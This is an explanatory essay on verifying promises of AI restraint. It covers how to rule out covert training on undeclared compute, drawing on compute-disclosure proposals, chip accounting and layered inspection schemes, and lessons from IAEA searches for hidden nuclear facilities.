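# The undeclared compute problem in verifying AI restraint

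## What a declaration of computing power shows and what it leaves open

Verifying AI restraint means checking that a developer or country that has promised to hold back its AI development is keeping that promise. Most proposals rely on monitoring compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres, and inspectors can count the chips and visit the data centres. The problem became practical in late 2026, when leading developers began to discuss "pacing", which means deliberately delaying more capable models. A promise to do this reassures competitors only if they can check it. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each lab set its own limits and not cross them until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his own data in *Measuring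 model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

Suppose a developer promises to use only a small share of its compute to make its models more capable. It declares its clusters (groups of chips wired together to work on one task) to an auditor and logs every job they run. The auditor reads the logs, visits the buildings, compares the electricity bills with the claimed workloads and confirms that the logs are accurate. A rival that fully trusts this confirmation still cannot tell whether the developer is training another model on undeclared chips, because the auditor checked only the clusters the developer declared.

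Declared compute consists of the chips listed in the developer's report. Undeclared compute consists of chips that could be used to train AI but are missing from the report. A covert project is a secret effort to train advanced AI on undeclared compute, in breach of the promise.

### How large a training run is

A language model is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the model predicts text well, and every adjustment requires arithmetic. One arithmetic operation on a chip is a FLOP, and the size of a training run, or its training compute, is its total FLOP. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, so legislators have used training compute as a proxy for capability when deciding which models deserve scrutiny, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains. Compute is also practical to verify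 because, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out, inspectors can measure it and only a small number of companies have much of it.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is the computing power of one H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak. In a real training run it manages perhaps 40% of that, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) therefore delivers

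100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

Each H100 draws up to 700 watts. With the rest of the server, the network and the cooling, the total is 1.3 to 1.5 kilowatts per chip, or 130 to 150 megawatts for the 100,000-chip cluster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) supports this estimate. It puts OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2024 at 386,000 H100 equivalents on 0.6 gigawatts, or 155 megawatts per 100,000. A year later the fleet had reached about 1.74 million H100 equivalents on 1.9 gigawatts, or 109 megawatts per 100,000. Newer chips do the same work on less electricity, so the power needed for a given run keeps falling.

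A figure of 3 × 10^26 FLOP is below those of the largest known training runs. In *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale*, Bhatia (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, took almost 10^27 operations in total. Before that, the largest run known to the research institute Epoch AI was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum user backslashN (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including later stages of training. A reply to that post adds that the word "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more.

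| Training run | Total FLOP | H100s needed for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| The worked example | 3 × 10^26 | 100,000 | 140 MW |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 160,000 | 225 MW |
| GPT-6 Astra | just under 10^27 | 320,000 | 450 MW |

The last two columns apply the worked example's assumptions to each run, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip, and do not describe the hardware the developers actually used. On these assumptions, a frontier training run, one about as large as those behind the most capable models of its time, would have needed between 45 and 450 megawatts of H100s in 2026. Even the low end is an industrial load. The low end is also a small part of what a leading developer has, since even 100,000 H100e is about 6% of Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025.

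### Correct and complete

A declaration is correct if what it lists is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. These terms come from nuclear inspection, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) learned in the 1990s that a state could pass inspection at every site it declared while running others it had not declared.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two goals. The first is to verify that declared uses of large-scale compute follow the rules. The second is to verify that there are no undeclared uses, which requires accounting for everything that happens inside known data centres and establishing that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. "Large-scale" here means thousands of AI chips working for several months.

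Much of the field's inventive work is on verifying declared uses. Engineers can tap the network cables between chips, compare power readings with the claimed workload, or rerun part of a training job to see whether it gives the claimed result. Taps and power meters must be installed next to chips that somebody has already located, so better ones make the verifier surer about those chips but reveal nothing about chips elsewhere.

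The probability that a developer is holding back is C × N, where C is the probability that all its declared compute kept to the rule and N is the probability that, if it did, no covert project runs elsewhere. Suppose N is 0.7 (an invented figure). An audit that raises C from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the product from 0.63 to 0.69, and even a perfect audit could raise it only to 0.70.

The two factors are not wholly independent, though. Records from declared clusters can sometimes reveal undeclared ones. If a company serves customers with a model and the logs contain no training run that could have produced it, somebody trained it elsewhere. This helps only when the secretly trained model is later moved to a declared machine. Closer monitoring of declared clusters also gives developers more reason to do forbidden work elsewhere, so improving C may make N somewhat worse.

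Outside estimates of a developer's total compute are currently too imprecise to rule out undeclared compute. Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's total at the end of 2025 runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100e. That spread is more than nine times the size of the cluster in the worked example.

### How compute goes missing from a declaration

Compute can escape a declaration in at least four ways, and a covert project could combine them.

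- **A hidden site.** The developer or country runs a data centre that it has told nobody about, or puts AI chips in a building that it has declared as something else.
- **Chips diverted before the count.** A middleman sells chips on before they reach any register. Smuggling on a large scale already happens: Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China illicitly through Malaysia.
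- **Capacity rented under another name.** The chips stand in a well-known data centre whose owner declares them honestly. The tenant is a subsidiary, a contractor or a friendly firm, and the work is really the developer's.
- **Capacity in another country.** The data centre lies outside the reach of whoever does the checking. There is nothing odd about foreign capacity in itself. OpenAI openly agreed in September 2026 to take dedicated capacity in two Malaysian data centres, as the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *GPT-6之后，算力暴涨的故事又讲得通了？*

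AI developers normally rent computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A register of owners would therefore miss most of what these two developers run, and a register of users depends on knowing who is actually using the hardware each tenant rents.

The pool of possible undeclared compute is also large. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Even if all five published complete declarations, those would probably leave out more than half of the world's AI compute. Nearly all of the rest is presumably used for ordinary commercial work, but a verifier who wants to rule out a covert project needs a reason to believe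 that.

### A current scheme

Developers have begun to publish such figures voluntarily. Anthropic included its compute allocation among the metrics in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and said it plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, produced the most detailed public design for regular, audited disclosures. Lifland (2026) argued for them in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, and Dean and Larsen (2026) described the procedure a week later in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

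Under the scheme, a company logs every workload with the chip type, the chip-hours used and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the log also records the code, the datasets and pointers to any further jobs it started. The company then converts the hours to a common unit and sorts the jobs by whether they make its models more capable. It publishes the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and short descriptions of some 30 randomly chosen projects from the part it calls harmless. A third-party auditor verifies the disclosure. In Dean and Larsen's example, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, 19% goes to serving customers and 7% is idle.

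The scope is all the compute that the company uses, including rented and foreign chips, which makes the definition much better than one based on ownership. In practice, the log starts with the machines on which the company has installed logging software, and the design relies on assumptions about everything else. Dean and Larsen list "external compute" among the attacks that worry them most, and they note that it can happen without explicit deception, when people drift towards whatever the metric doesn't count. Their remedy is a statement in each report that the company does no such work, made through a channel that punishes false reporting. That channel would at first be the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large developers, and later financial disclosures or a dedicated law. On this point, a competitor gets a promise backed by a penalty, which is a different kind of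 evidence from an audited log. The promise may still be worth a lot, since a chief executive who could face liability has good reason to find out what the company's staff and partners are doing.

If a company falsely states that it does no capabilities research on undeclared chips, its real total could be well above what it reports. Larsen and Dean (2026), in a summary of the proposal under the same title, suggest capping capabilities research at 15% of compute. Suppose a company declares one million H100e and devotes exactly 150,000 to capabilities, as the cap allows. If it also trains on 100,000 hidden H100e, its real capabilities compute is 250,000, two-thirds more than it reports. Every figure for the declared chips is still true. The only false line in the disclosure is the statement that the company does no such work elsewhere, which cannot be checked from the logs.

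Lifland identifies the same weakness. He says an auditor must check both that the visible compute is used as claimed and that no hidden compute is in use. His best guess is that nearly every pacing proposal requires verifying the inventory as well as the allocation. Dean and Larsen consider their own baseline too weak to verify a slowdown under pressure, but argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's compute, the error for a developer the size of OpenAI at the end of 2025 would be about 105,000 H100e, enough for the run in the worked example.

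### A company's promise and a country's

The scheme is designed for companies, which have trouble hiding a large cluster. The chipmaker has a record of the sale. If the company rents the cluster, the owner has billing records, and the power utility knows roughly how much electricity the building uses. Employees can quit and talk to a regulator or a newspaper. Most importantly, a government can demand each of these records and prosecute anyone who falsifies them. This power gives the statement about external compute its force. A dishonest company would have to keep all these parties quiet or deceive them at the same time.

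A country can own the utility, direct the landlord, appoint the auditor and jail the whistleblower, and no court has authority over it as one does over a company that lies to its shareholders. Baker and colleagues therefore require verification to work even against states determined to conceal a violation, which is a harder test than corporate schemes face. They list some methods that can apply to hidden sites as well as declared ones, such as whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, but they rate the effectiveness of all three as unclear. For whistleblower programmes, it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they stay, and a state has more ways than a company to secure that loyalty. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the available mechanisms as uneven in maturity and in need of further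 testing.

Many cases fall between a company's promise and a country's. A government that strongly wants its leading developer to win can excuse the landlord and the utility from answering questions, and a foreign rival should then treat the company's promise much like the country's. A country that imports its chips, however, does not control its foreign suppliers' sales records.

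## Four views on whether secret training can be ruled out

People who study verification accept that a declaration can be correct but incomplete. They disagree about whether a government could ever be confident that a rival has no covert project, and what that confidence would be based on. Four views are common, and many people agree with parts of several.

### Nobody can prove that a hidden cluster does not exist

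If a search finds nothing, either there is nothing to find or the searchers missed it. The chance that a check fails to notice a violation that is really there is its miss probability. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival runs a covert project, and it then carries out a search with a miss probability of 30%. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to

(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90) ≈ 3%.

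If a search with a 10% chance of missing secret training found nothing, the probability that such training is happening would fall to about 1%. All these figures are invented. No realistic search would reduce the probability to zero, and a president cannot use a formula to decide whether 3% is low enough.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) draws a lesson from the 1963 dispute between the United States and the Soviet Union over how many inspections a nuclear test ban needed each year. Each side chose its number by making a political judgement about how much doubt to accept, rather than deriving it from seismology.

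Daley also thinks that attempts to reduce the doubt tend to cause new problems. Drawing on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, he notes that more access gives a verifier more assurance but can also reveal weaknesses that the verifier could exploit in a later crisis or war. Governments therefore restrict access, and some doubt remains. Better AI tools help inspectors spot violations in the data they receive, but also help them work out secrets from it. Domestic opponents of the agreement can point to the remaining doubt and demand still more assurance. In the example above, a senator who initially thought a covert project was as likely as not could still put the chance at 23% after the same empty search.

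This tension is probably worse for undeclared compute. An auditor of a declared cluster needs answers about one known set of machines, and engineers can try to design equipment that releases only those answers. An inspector looking for undeclared chips has to see inside buildings that supposedly have nothing to do with AI, including some military sites.

Daley still considers limited monitoring promising. His test case is an agreement under which the United States and China declare in advance any training run above a set size. Each side gets a warning, and both can keep developing AI. A government that is still developing AI loses less from a hidden run than one that has stopped, so it can presumably accept more doubt. But the agreement makes sense only if neither side expects a small lead to last. If a large enough lead in AI could become permanent, the leader would have little reason to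 join.

Others doubt the verification tools more than the logic. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Singer called these tools essential but said the science behind them was in its early stages and it was not yet clear what was technically possible. The discussion took place in September 2026, shortly after leaders of several AI companies called for slower development.

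Naci Cankaya is designing a system to check the work done in declared data centres, and the design doesn't cover hidden ones. A reader objected that the system would fail if a government and its companies could build data centres without the verifier knowing. Cankaya agreed, called this a very important upstream problem, and said that its solutions seemed more political than technical. This is slightly more hopeful than it sounds, because a government can agree to let inspectors look for hidden buildings.

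### Many imperfect checks can expose a large project

Baker and colleagues accept that any one check may fail, so they propose combining checks that fail for different reasons. They describe six largely independent layers, three based on hardware and three on people, and argue that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance on its own.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, make a similar case with ten methods. Five need no permission from the suspected country: satellite and other remote images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. They class these as national technical means, a state's own ways of watching another from outside. Three require the country to let inspectors visit data centres, chip factories or AI developers. The last two need rules about hardware, so that chips report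 their location or raise an alarm when used for a forbidden purpose.

None of the ten methods is foolproof, and Wasil and colleagues suggest ways around them. The owner of a data centre could put it underground and pump its heat into a large body of water, or place it inside a power plant to disguise its energy use. Shell companies can hide the payments. A small, secretive staff is less likely to produce a whistleblower. The hope is that, used together, the methods will cover gaps in one another.

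The evasions also interfere with each other, which makes the case stronger. Building an underground hall for tens of thousands of chips takes construction crews, electricians and cooling engineers, so it is hard to keep the staff small. Older chips may escape customs checks, but they need more electricity for the same work and so produce more heat to hide.

Suppose four checks each have a 50% chance of missing a covert project. If they fail independently, the project escapes all four about 6% of the time (0.5 to the fourth power). If they always fail together, perhaps because one security service has planned against all of them, it escapes half the time. The chance of detection therefore depends heavily on how close "largely independent" checks are to fully independent.

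An inspection can also be useful without finding any chips. Baker and colleagues note that a government in breach might refuse to cooperate. In nuclear non-proliferation, others can take such a refusal as a sign of a violation, and an AI agreement could make the refusal itself a breach. A cheating government would then have to let inspectors in or expose itself by refusing.

People who hold this view do not promise certainty. Wasil and colleagues want "early and reliable" warnings, meaning that detection is very likely and comes before the cheater gains any meaningful advantage. A 90-day training run leaves little time for that, although building and equipping a large site beforehand would give observers longer. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified, but they expect that states could get around the hardware layers until there is much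 more research and testing.

### Follow the chips instead of looking for buildings

A government can put AI chips in a steelworks, a tunnel or an office block, but it has much less choice about where to get them. Only a few companies can design them and only a few factories can make them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) names Nvidia and Huawei among the designers, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China among the manufacturers.

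Chip accounting is attractive because it can set an upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster, wherever it is and however well disguised. A verifier compares the number of chips made and sold with the number declared. If the count is right, a hidden cluster can contain no more chips than the number missing. Satellites and whistleblowers cannot provide such a limit, because when they reveal nothing, the verifier does not learn how much they could have missed.

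The limit restricts how fast a covert project can train, but not how large the project can eventually become. Suppose a count shows that at most 20,000 H100e are missing worldwide. On the assumptions used earlier for the 100,000-chip cluster, they would need about 144 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP, the upper limit for most 2026 Claude models. In a year they could reach 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. An agreement lasting many years would therefore need a tighter count than one lasting a few months.

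The most detailed proposal along these lines comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers believe that superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones as they leave the factories, and monitor what they are used for. The paper cites Scher and Thiergart (2024), Harack and colleagues (2025), and Baker and colleagues for this approach.

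The draft forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is far below the scale of current frontier training and about a thousandth of the figure for GPT-6 Astra. It requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. On the same assumptions as before, about 320 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days while drawing less than half a megawatt. A search for suspicious buildings is unlikely to find such a site, because many ordinary businesses use that much power. The draft therefore also forbids keeping more than 16 H100e together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

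Factory records help most with new chips, because an inspector can follow each one from the start. Millions of older chips have already gone to customers, and some have since changed hands. Scher and colleagues would look for these by combining supply-chain records with mandatory reporting, intelligence work, power monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections (short-notice visits to undeclared sites under suspicion). This means they would use most of the tools on Wasil and colleagues' list. They think the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but warn that delay makes robust monitoring harder as hardware spreads and supply-chain bottlenecks loosen.

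### Limit what a hidden project could achieve

The AI Futures Project, led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, assumes some chips will stay hidden. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two countries control the supply of new chips, track down existing ones and move them into data centres that both can audit.

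Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten that the project estimates the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a covert effort using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The two governments should therefore finish what they need the agreement for within that time, rather than try to find every chip. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, argue similarly that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare, and that a project running on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones.

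The assumption that some chips stay hidden also affects how participants in the plan should improve their models. A model can improve through more compute or through better algorithms, the methods by which it learns. A co-author of the plan argues in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* that participants should rely mainly on more compute, because algorithms are information that a covert project can copy, whereas guards can physically protect a data centre. The open projects would then keep growing in a way that a covert project could not easily imitate.

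This growth makes it harder to rule out a hidden cluster of any given size, as the same co-author acknowledges. To rule out 100,000 hidden H100e, a verifier must account for 99.5% of the world's stock if the total is 20 million, and 99.95% if it is 200 million. But a hidden cluster of that size also matters less compared with the open projects as the stock grows. Whether the growth helps overall depends on whether the danger comes from falling behind a rival or from anyone training a sufficiently dangerous model. The MIRI draft mainly addresses the second danger, which a larger legal fleet does little to reduce.

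*Additional research for Plan A* reports that the team's members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. The plan's co-author thinks the agreement is more likely to break down than to be overtaken by a covert project, but still puts the risk of being overtaken at around 20%.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement raised the more basic objection that, if researchers keep publishing, somebody may find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Restrictions on giant data centres would then do little. Another commenter thought this unlikely, arguing that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of compute, but agreed that the question was important. Alexander accepts part of the worry. He says that agreements that do not require trust become impossible once a few scattered supercomputers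 can train a dangerous model, which is one reason the plan has a deadline.

Others would limit a hidden project by leaving it fewer chips. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (Krueger, 2026) proposes getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. TSMC owns the most advanced factories, which depend on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and those machines use lenses from the German company Zeiss. Governments could therefore shut down production at a few points. They could compensate the companies and buy back unaccounted-for chips, perhaps well above the market price, to encourage holders to come forward.

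Krueger expects this effort to miss some chips. He warns that those chips will become more dangerous as chip technology spreads and publicly available models improve, which he sees as a reason to start early.

### The points in dispute

A single agreement can combine these views, and most of the proposals do so to some extent. How much weight each view deserves depends largely on seven questions.

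1. How good did nuclear inspectors become at finding undeclared facilities? If broad access let them find such facilities in time, Baker and colleagues have an encouraging precedent. If they mostly depended on luck or on tips, Daley's emphasis on remaining doubt looks more appropriate. Daley himself warns that the comparison is one of method. Some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting parity, and a race for a permanent lead in AI may offer no such basis.

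2. Would missing chips show up in a count? The approach of Scher and colleagues needs an error smaller than the cluster that they want to exclude. That is a demanding standard for chips that companies sold before anyone was counting.

3. Can a verifier tell who is using rented or foreign chips? Daley notes that even an agreement between two countries would need help from others that host chips and cloud services.

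4. Can anyone hide a large data centre? Alexander thinks the biggest are too large and use too much power for that. Wasil and colleagues list several ways to disguise one, and a covert project might not need the biggest.

5. Can a developer split one training run among many small sites? If so, satellites and power data would have much less to find, and the MIRI draft's limit of 16 chips would become far more important. A chip count would still work, because splitting up a cluster does not change the number of chips missing.

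6. How far could a hidden project get? The AI Futures Project's answer of more than a decade depends on how quickly algorithms improve, how many of them leak, and whether the open projects keep moving. A hidden cluster that could never catch up with a growing industry might still overtake one that had stopped.

7. How low could all the measures together push the risk? The answer depends on how often the checks would fail at the same time. Even a very low figure would leave governments to decide whether they could accept it.

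## What inspectors learned from undeclared nuclear facilities

Nuclear inspectors have searched for undeclared facilities since the early 1990s, so people designing an AI agreement can study cases in which a state hid something and others found it. In most of those cases, the first clue came from an intelligence agency or a dissident group, and inspectors then used their access rights to confirm it.

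### How safeguards worked before 1991

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, nearly every state without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them. Each signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which lets the IAEA check that its nuclear material is used only for peaceful purposes. The most sensitive materials are plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant can separate it out. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7% in natural uranium to around 90% for a typical weapon.

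*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes nuclear inspections as a routine much like a financial audit. The state reports its facilities and keeps accounts of the nuclear material that arrives, leaves and remains. Inspectors visit, count the containers, measure some of them and compare the building with its declared design. Cameras and tamper-evident seals help inspectors detect changes made between visits.

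Random sampling reduces how much inspectors have to measure. Suppose a state has secretly taken some material from 20 of a facility's 1,000 containers. Inspectors who carefully measure a random 11% of the containers have about a 90% chance of including at least one of the 20, because the chance of missing them all is 0.89^20, or about 10%. If the state has instead emptied two containers, inspectors must check about 68% of them for the same chance, but a quick, rough measurement is enough to detect an empty container. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a detection probability of 90 to 95%.

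Sampling works because inspectors have a list to sample from. They cannot select a facility that is missing from the list, however many containers they measure elsewhere.

The IAEA also had to decide how much missing material would matter and how quickly inspectors needed to notice the loss. Its safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing. Timely detection means noticing the loss before the state can turn the material into weapon parts. The quantities and conversion times below come from the IAEA, and the usual inspection intervals come from Baker.

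| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | Inspection interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxide or another compound | The same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 12 months |

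Inspections of the most dangerous material are too far apart to catch every diversion in time. A state that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection could finish the bomb parts about three weeks before the next one. Baker reports that critics argue a bomb needs perhaps only an eighth of a significant quantity, and that modern enrichment is faster than the schedule assumes. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an advisory group proposed the original values in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the IAEA accepted them on that basis.

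Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity from a facility under these safeguards. States that wanted a weapon built separate facilities instead. The agreements legally covered all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, declared or not, but gave inspectors few ways to look for undeclared material. The IAEA could request a special inspection of another site, but in practice it needed credible evidence of a violation first, and it rarely made a request.

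Baker cites experts who offer several explanations for this gap, mostly without much evidence. Negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find secret facilities and report them. They thought that few states could build everything needed for a weapon on their own, and that governments would never accept inspectors roaming their territory. They also knew of no good way for inspectors to find hidden sites.

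### Iraq

Iraq was a member of the treaty and accepted regular inspections. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret effort to enrich uranium, partly in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. The Congressional Research Service (2017), which advises the US Congress, describes the weapons programme as "virtually undetected" by the annual inspections of Iraq's declared facilities. Those inspections did roughly what they were designed to do, since most of the declared material was in its recorded location.

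Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme came to light only because Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. The UN Security Council then gave inspectors powers well beyond their usual ones, and they found that Iraq had come close to making a weapon. They also learned that, after invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq had planned to seize the safeguarded uranium at one of its reactors. It dropped the plan after coalition bombing happened to destroy other equipment it needed. A state may therefore comply at its declared sites for years and then break the rules there in a crisis, once its hidden facilities are ready to use the material.

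In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct, a change it attributes to Iraq and to later events in North Korea. Some improvements needed no new law. For example, inspectors could already take environmental samples at declared sites and demand design information earlier, but had not been doing so. Wider access required governments' consent, so in May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol as a template for agreements with them.

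### What the Additional Protocol added

The protocol is voluntary, and each state that accepts it must ratify its own version. But under the foreword to the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional* (INFCIRC/540), a state with a comprehensive agreement must include all the model's measures in its version.

**Wider declarations.** Article 2 of the model requires a state to report much more than its nuclear material. It must describe every building on a nuclear site, including those without nuclear material, and report its uranium mines, certain waste, relevant research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges for enriching uranium. The state has 180 days to make its first declaration and must report exports quarterly, according to a fact sheet from the US nuclear security agency NNSA (2020).

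The additional reports help even if a state lies. An unreported centrifuge workshop might have broken no rule before the protocol, but failing to report one is a violation under it. Inspectors who find an unreported workshop also have good reason to suspect a hidden enrichment plant. The reports let inspectors compare more facts, such as how many centrifuges a workshop has made and how many the state has installed.

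The Additional Protocol gives inspectors "complementary access" to more places, so they can check that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, resolve a question or inconsistency, or confirm that a closed facility is closed. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021) puts the usual notice at 24 hours or more. If inspectors are already on a nuclear site, they can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice.

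Access to a place the state never declared comes with more conditions. Inspectors may ask to visit any location, but at first they may only take environmental samples. If the samples don't resolve the question, they may look around and use radiation detectors. A state that cannot provide access must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the IAEA at a neighbouring location or by other means. The Model Additional Protocol also forbids the IAEA to check the additional declarations "mechanistically or systematically". Inspectors therefore need a reason to pick a place, which makes outside information very valuable to them.

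In environmental sampling, an inspector wipes a surface with a cloth and sends the cloth to a laboratory, which looks for tiny particles of nuclear material. The mix of isotopes in a particle can show whether someone enriched the uranium and how far. Enrichment plants scatter these particles, which are hard to remove completely, so inspectors can sometimes detect past enrichment in a building that is now empty.

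### What the "broader conclusion" asserts

For a state with both agreements in force, the IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful activities. To do so, it must find no indication that declared material has been diverted, that declared sites have been used for undeclared production, or that there is undeclared nuclear material or activity anywhere in the state.

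The IAEA's conclusion sounds more certain than the findings behind it. Inspectors found no sign of a violation, and the agency judged that they had looked well enough to say that none existed. The agency does not attach a probability to that judgement. According to its glossary, absolute assurance is impossible and the agency can offer only "credible assurances". The conclusion also covers only what the state is doing now and does not predict what it will do later.

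For declared material, the IAEA can design its sampling to reach a chosen detection probability. It has no comparable figure for a hidden plant, because the chance of finding one depends partly on what spies and satellites happen to detect. Baker also found no independent IAEA process for detecting undeclared sites that was as thorough as its checks at declared ones. A government that hears the broader conclusion therefore learns that the search found nothing, but not how likely it was to miss a hidden plant. The government needs both to update its view of a rival.

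The IAEA withholds the conclusion when it is unsure. It reported that 137 states had both agreements in force in 2024. It drew the broader conclusion for 75 of them, and for 61 others it could conclude only that their declared material had stayed in peaceful use. In 2021, it was still evaluating whether 60 of 132 such states had undeclared activities. Most of these states are probably hiding nothing, and the backlog reflects how long it takes to become confident about a whole country.

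### Who found the hidden facilities

Six of the best-known cases differ a good deal in what the state hid and how it came to light.

| Case | What the state hid | For how long | Who found it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Uranium enrichment and weapons work | About ten years, until 1991 | Inspectors with special powers after a war, helped by intelligence and defectors |
| Natanz, Iran | A large enrichment plant under construction | About two years, until 2002 | Intelligence agencies or an exiled dissident group |
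| Fordow, Iran | An enrichment plant inside a mountain | About three years, until 2009 | Western intelligence agencies |
| Syria | A nearly finished reactor | About six years, until 2007 | Israeli intelligence, before Israel bombed it |
| North Korea | Uranium enrichment | From about the late 1990s, and still only partly disclosed | US intelligence raised it in 2002, and North Korea showed visiting American scientists a plant in 2010 |
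| South Korea | Small enrichment and plutonium experiments | From 4 to more than 20 years, until 2004 | South Korea itself, while preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol |

Intelligence agencies or dissidents supplied the first known lead in four of the six cases. In Iraq, inspectors made many of the discoveries themselves, but under powers they received after the country's military defeat. South Korea disclosed its own experiments. None of the six cases began with a routine inspection. Baker, who counts states instead of facilities, similarly found that intelligence tips mainly prompted the IAEA's investigations of undeclared facilities in three of four states, with Iraq the exception.

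It can be uncertain who discovered an undeclared facility. Many people credit an Iranian dissident group with revealing Natanz, but Baker finds it plausible that US intelligence had told the IAEA first. Iran notified the IAEA about Fordow shortly before Western governments announced it, reportedly because Iran had learned that those governments already knew.

Access was still useful once somebody had a lead. An intelligence agency's accusation may be mistaken or dishonest, and other governments cannot easily examine its evidence. Inspectors can visit the site, take samples and put the answers to their questions on record. When the IAEA asked Syria about some suspicious material, Syria said it was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents gave its use as acid filtration. The IAEA eventually concluded that the building, which Israel had bombed several years earlier,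 had "very likely" been a reactor.

Inspectors had also discovered undeclared activity in North Korea themselves, before the dispute about enrichment. When they first checked its declaration in 1992, they found from evidence inside a declared site that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. But North Korea resisted further inspection, later left the treaty and built nuclear weapons.

The record partly supports both Daley, who stresses the doubt that remains after any search, and Baker and colleagues, who want to combine many checks. Inspectors were poor at finding hidden facilities by themselves. Intelligence agencies found several but needed inspectors to make the findings credible to other countries. An AI agreement that relied on inspectors alone or intelligence agencies alone would lose much of what made the nuclear system work.

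These six discoveries don't show what share of undeclared facilities the world eventually finds, because any that remain hidden are missing from the list. If states built twelve, for example, half went undiscovered. Baker gives two reasons to think that few successful weapons programmes remain secret. States want nuclear weapons partly for deterrence and prestige, which require others to know about them, and new leaders sometimes disclose what their predecessors hid. The reasoning about deterrence transfers poorly to AI, because a government could use a secretly trained model for research or hacking without telling anyone that it exists.

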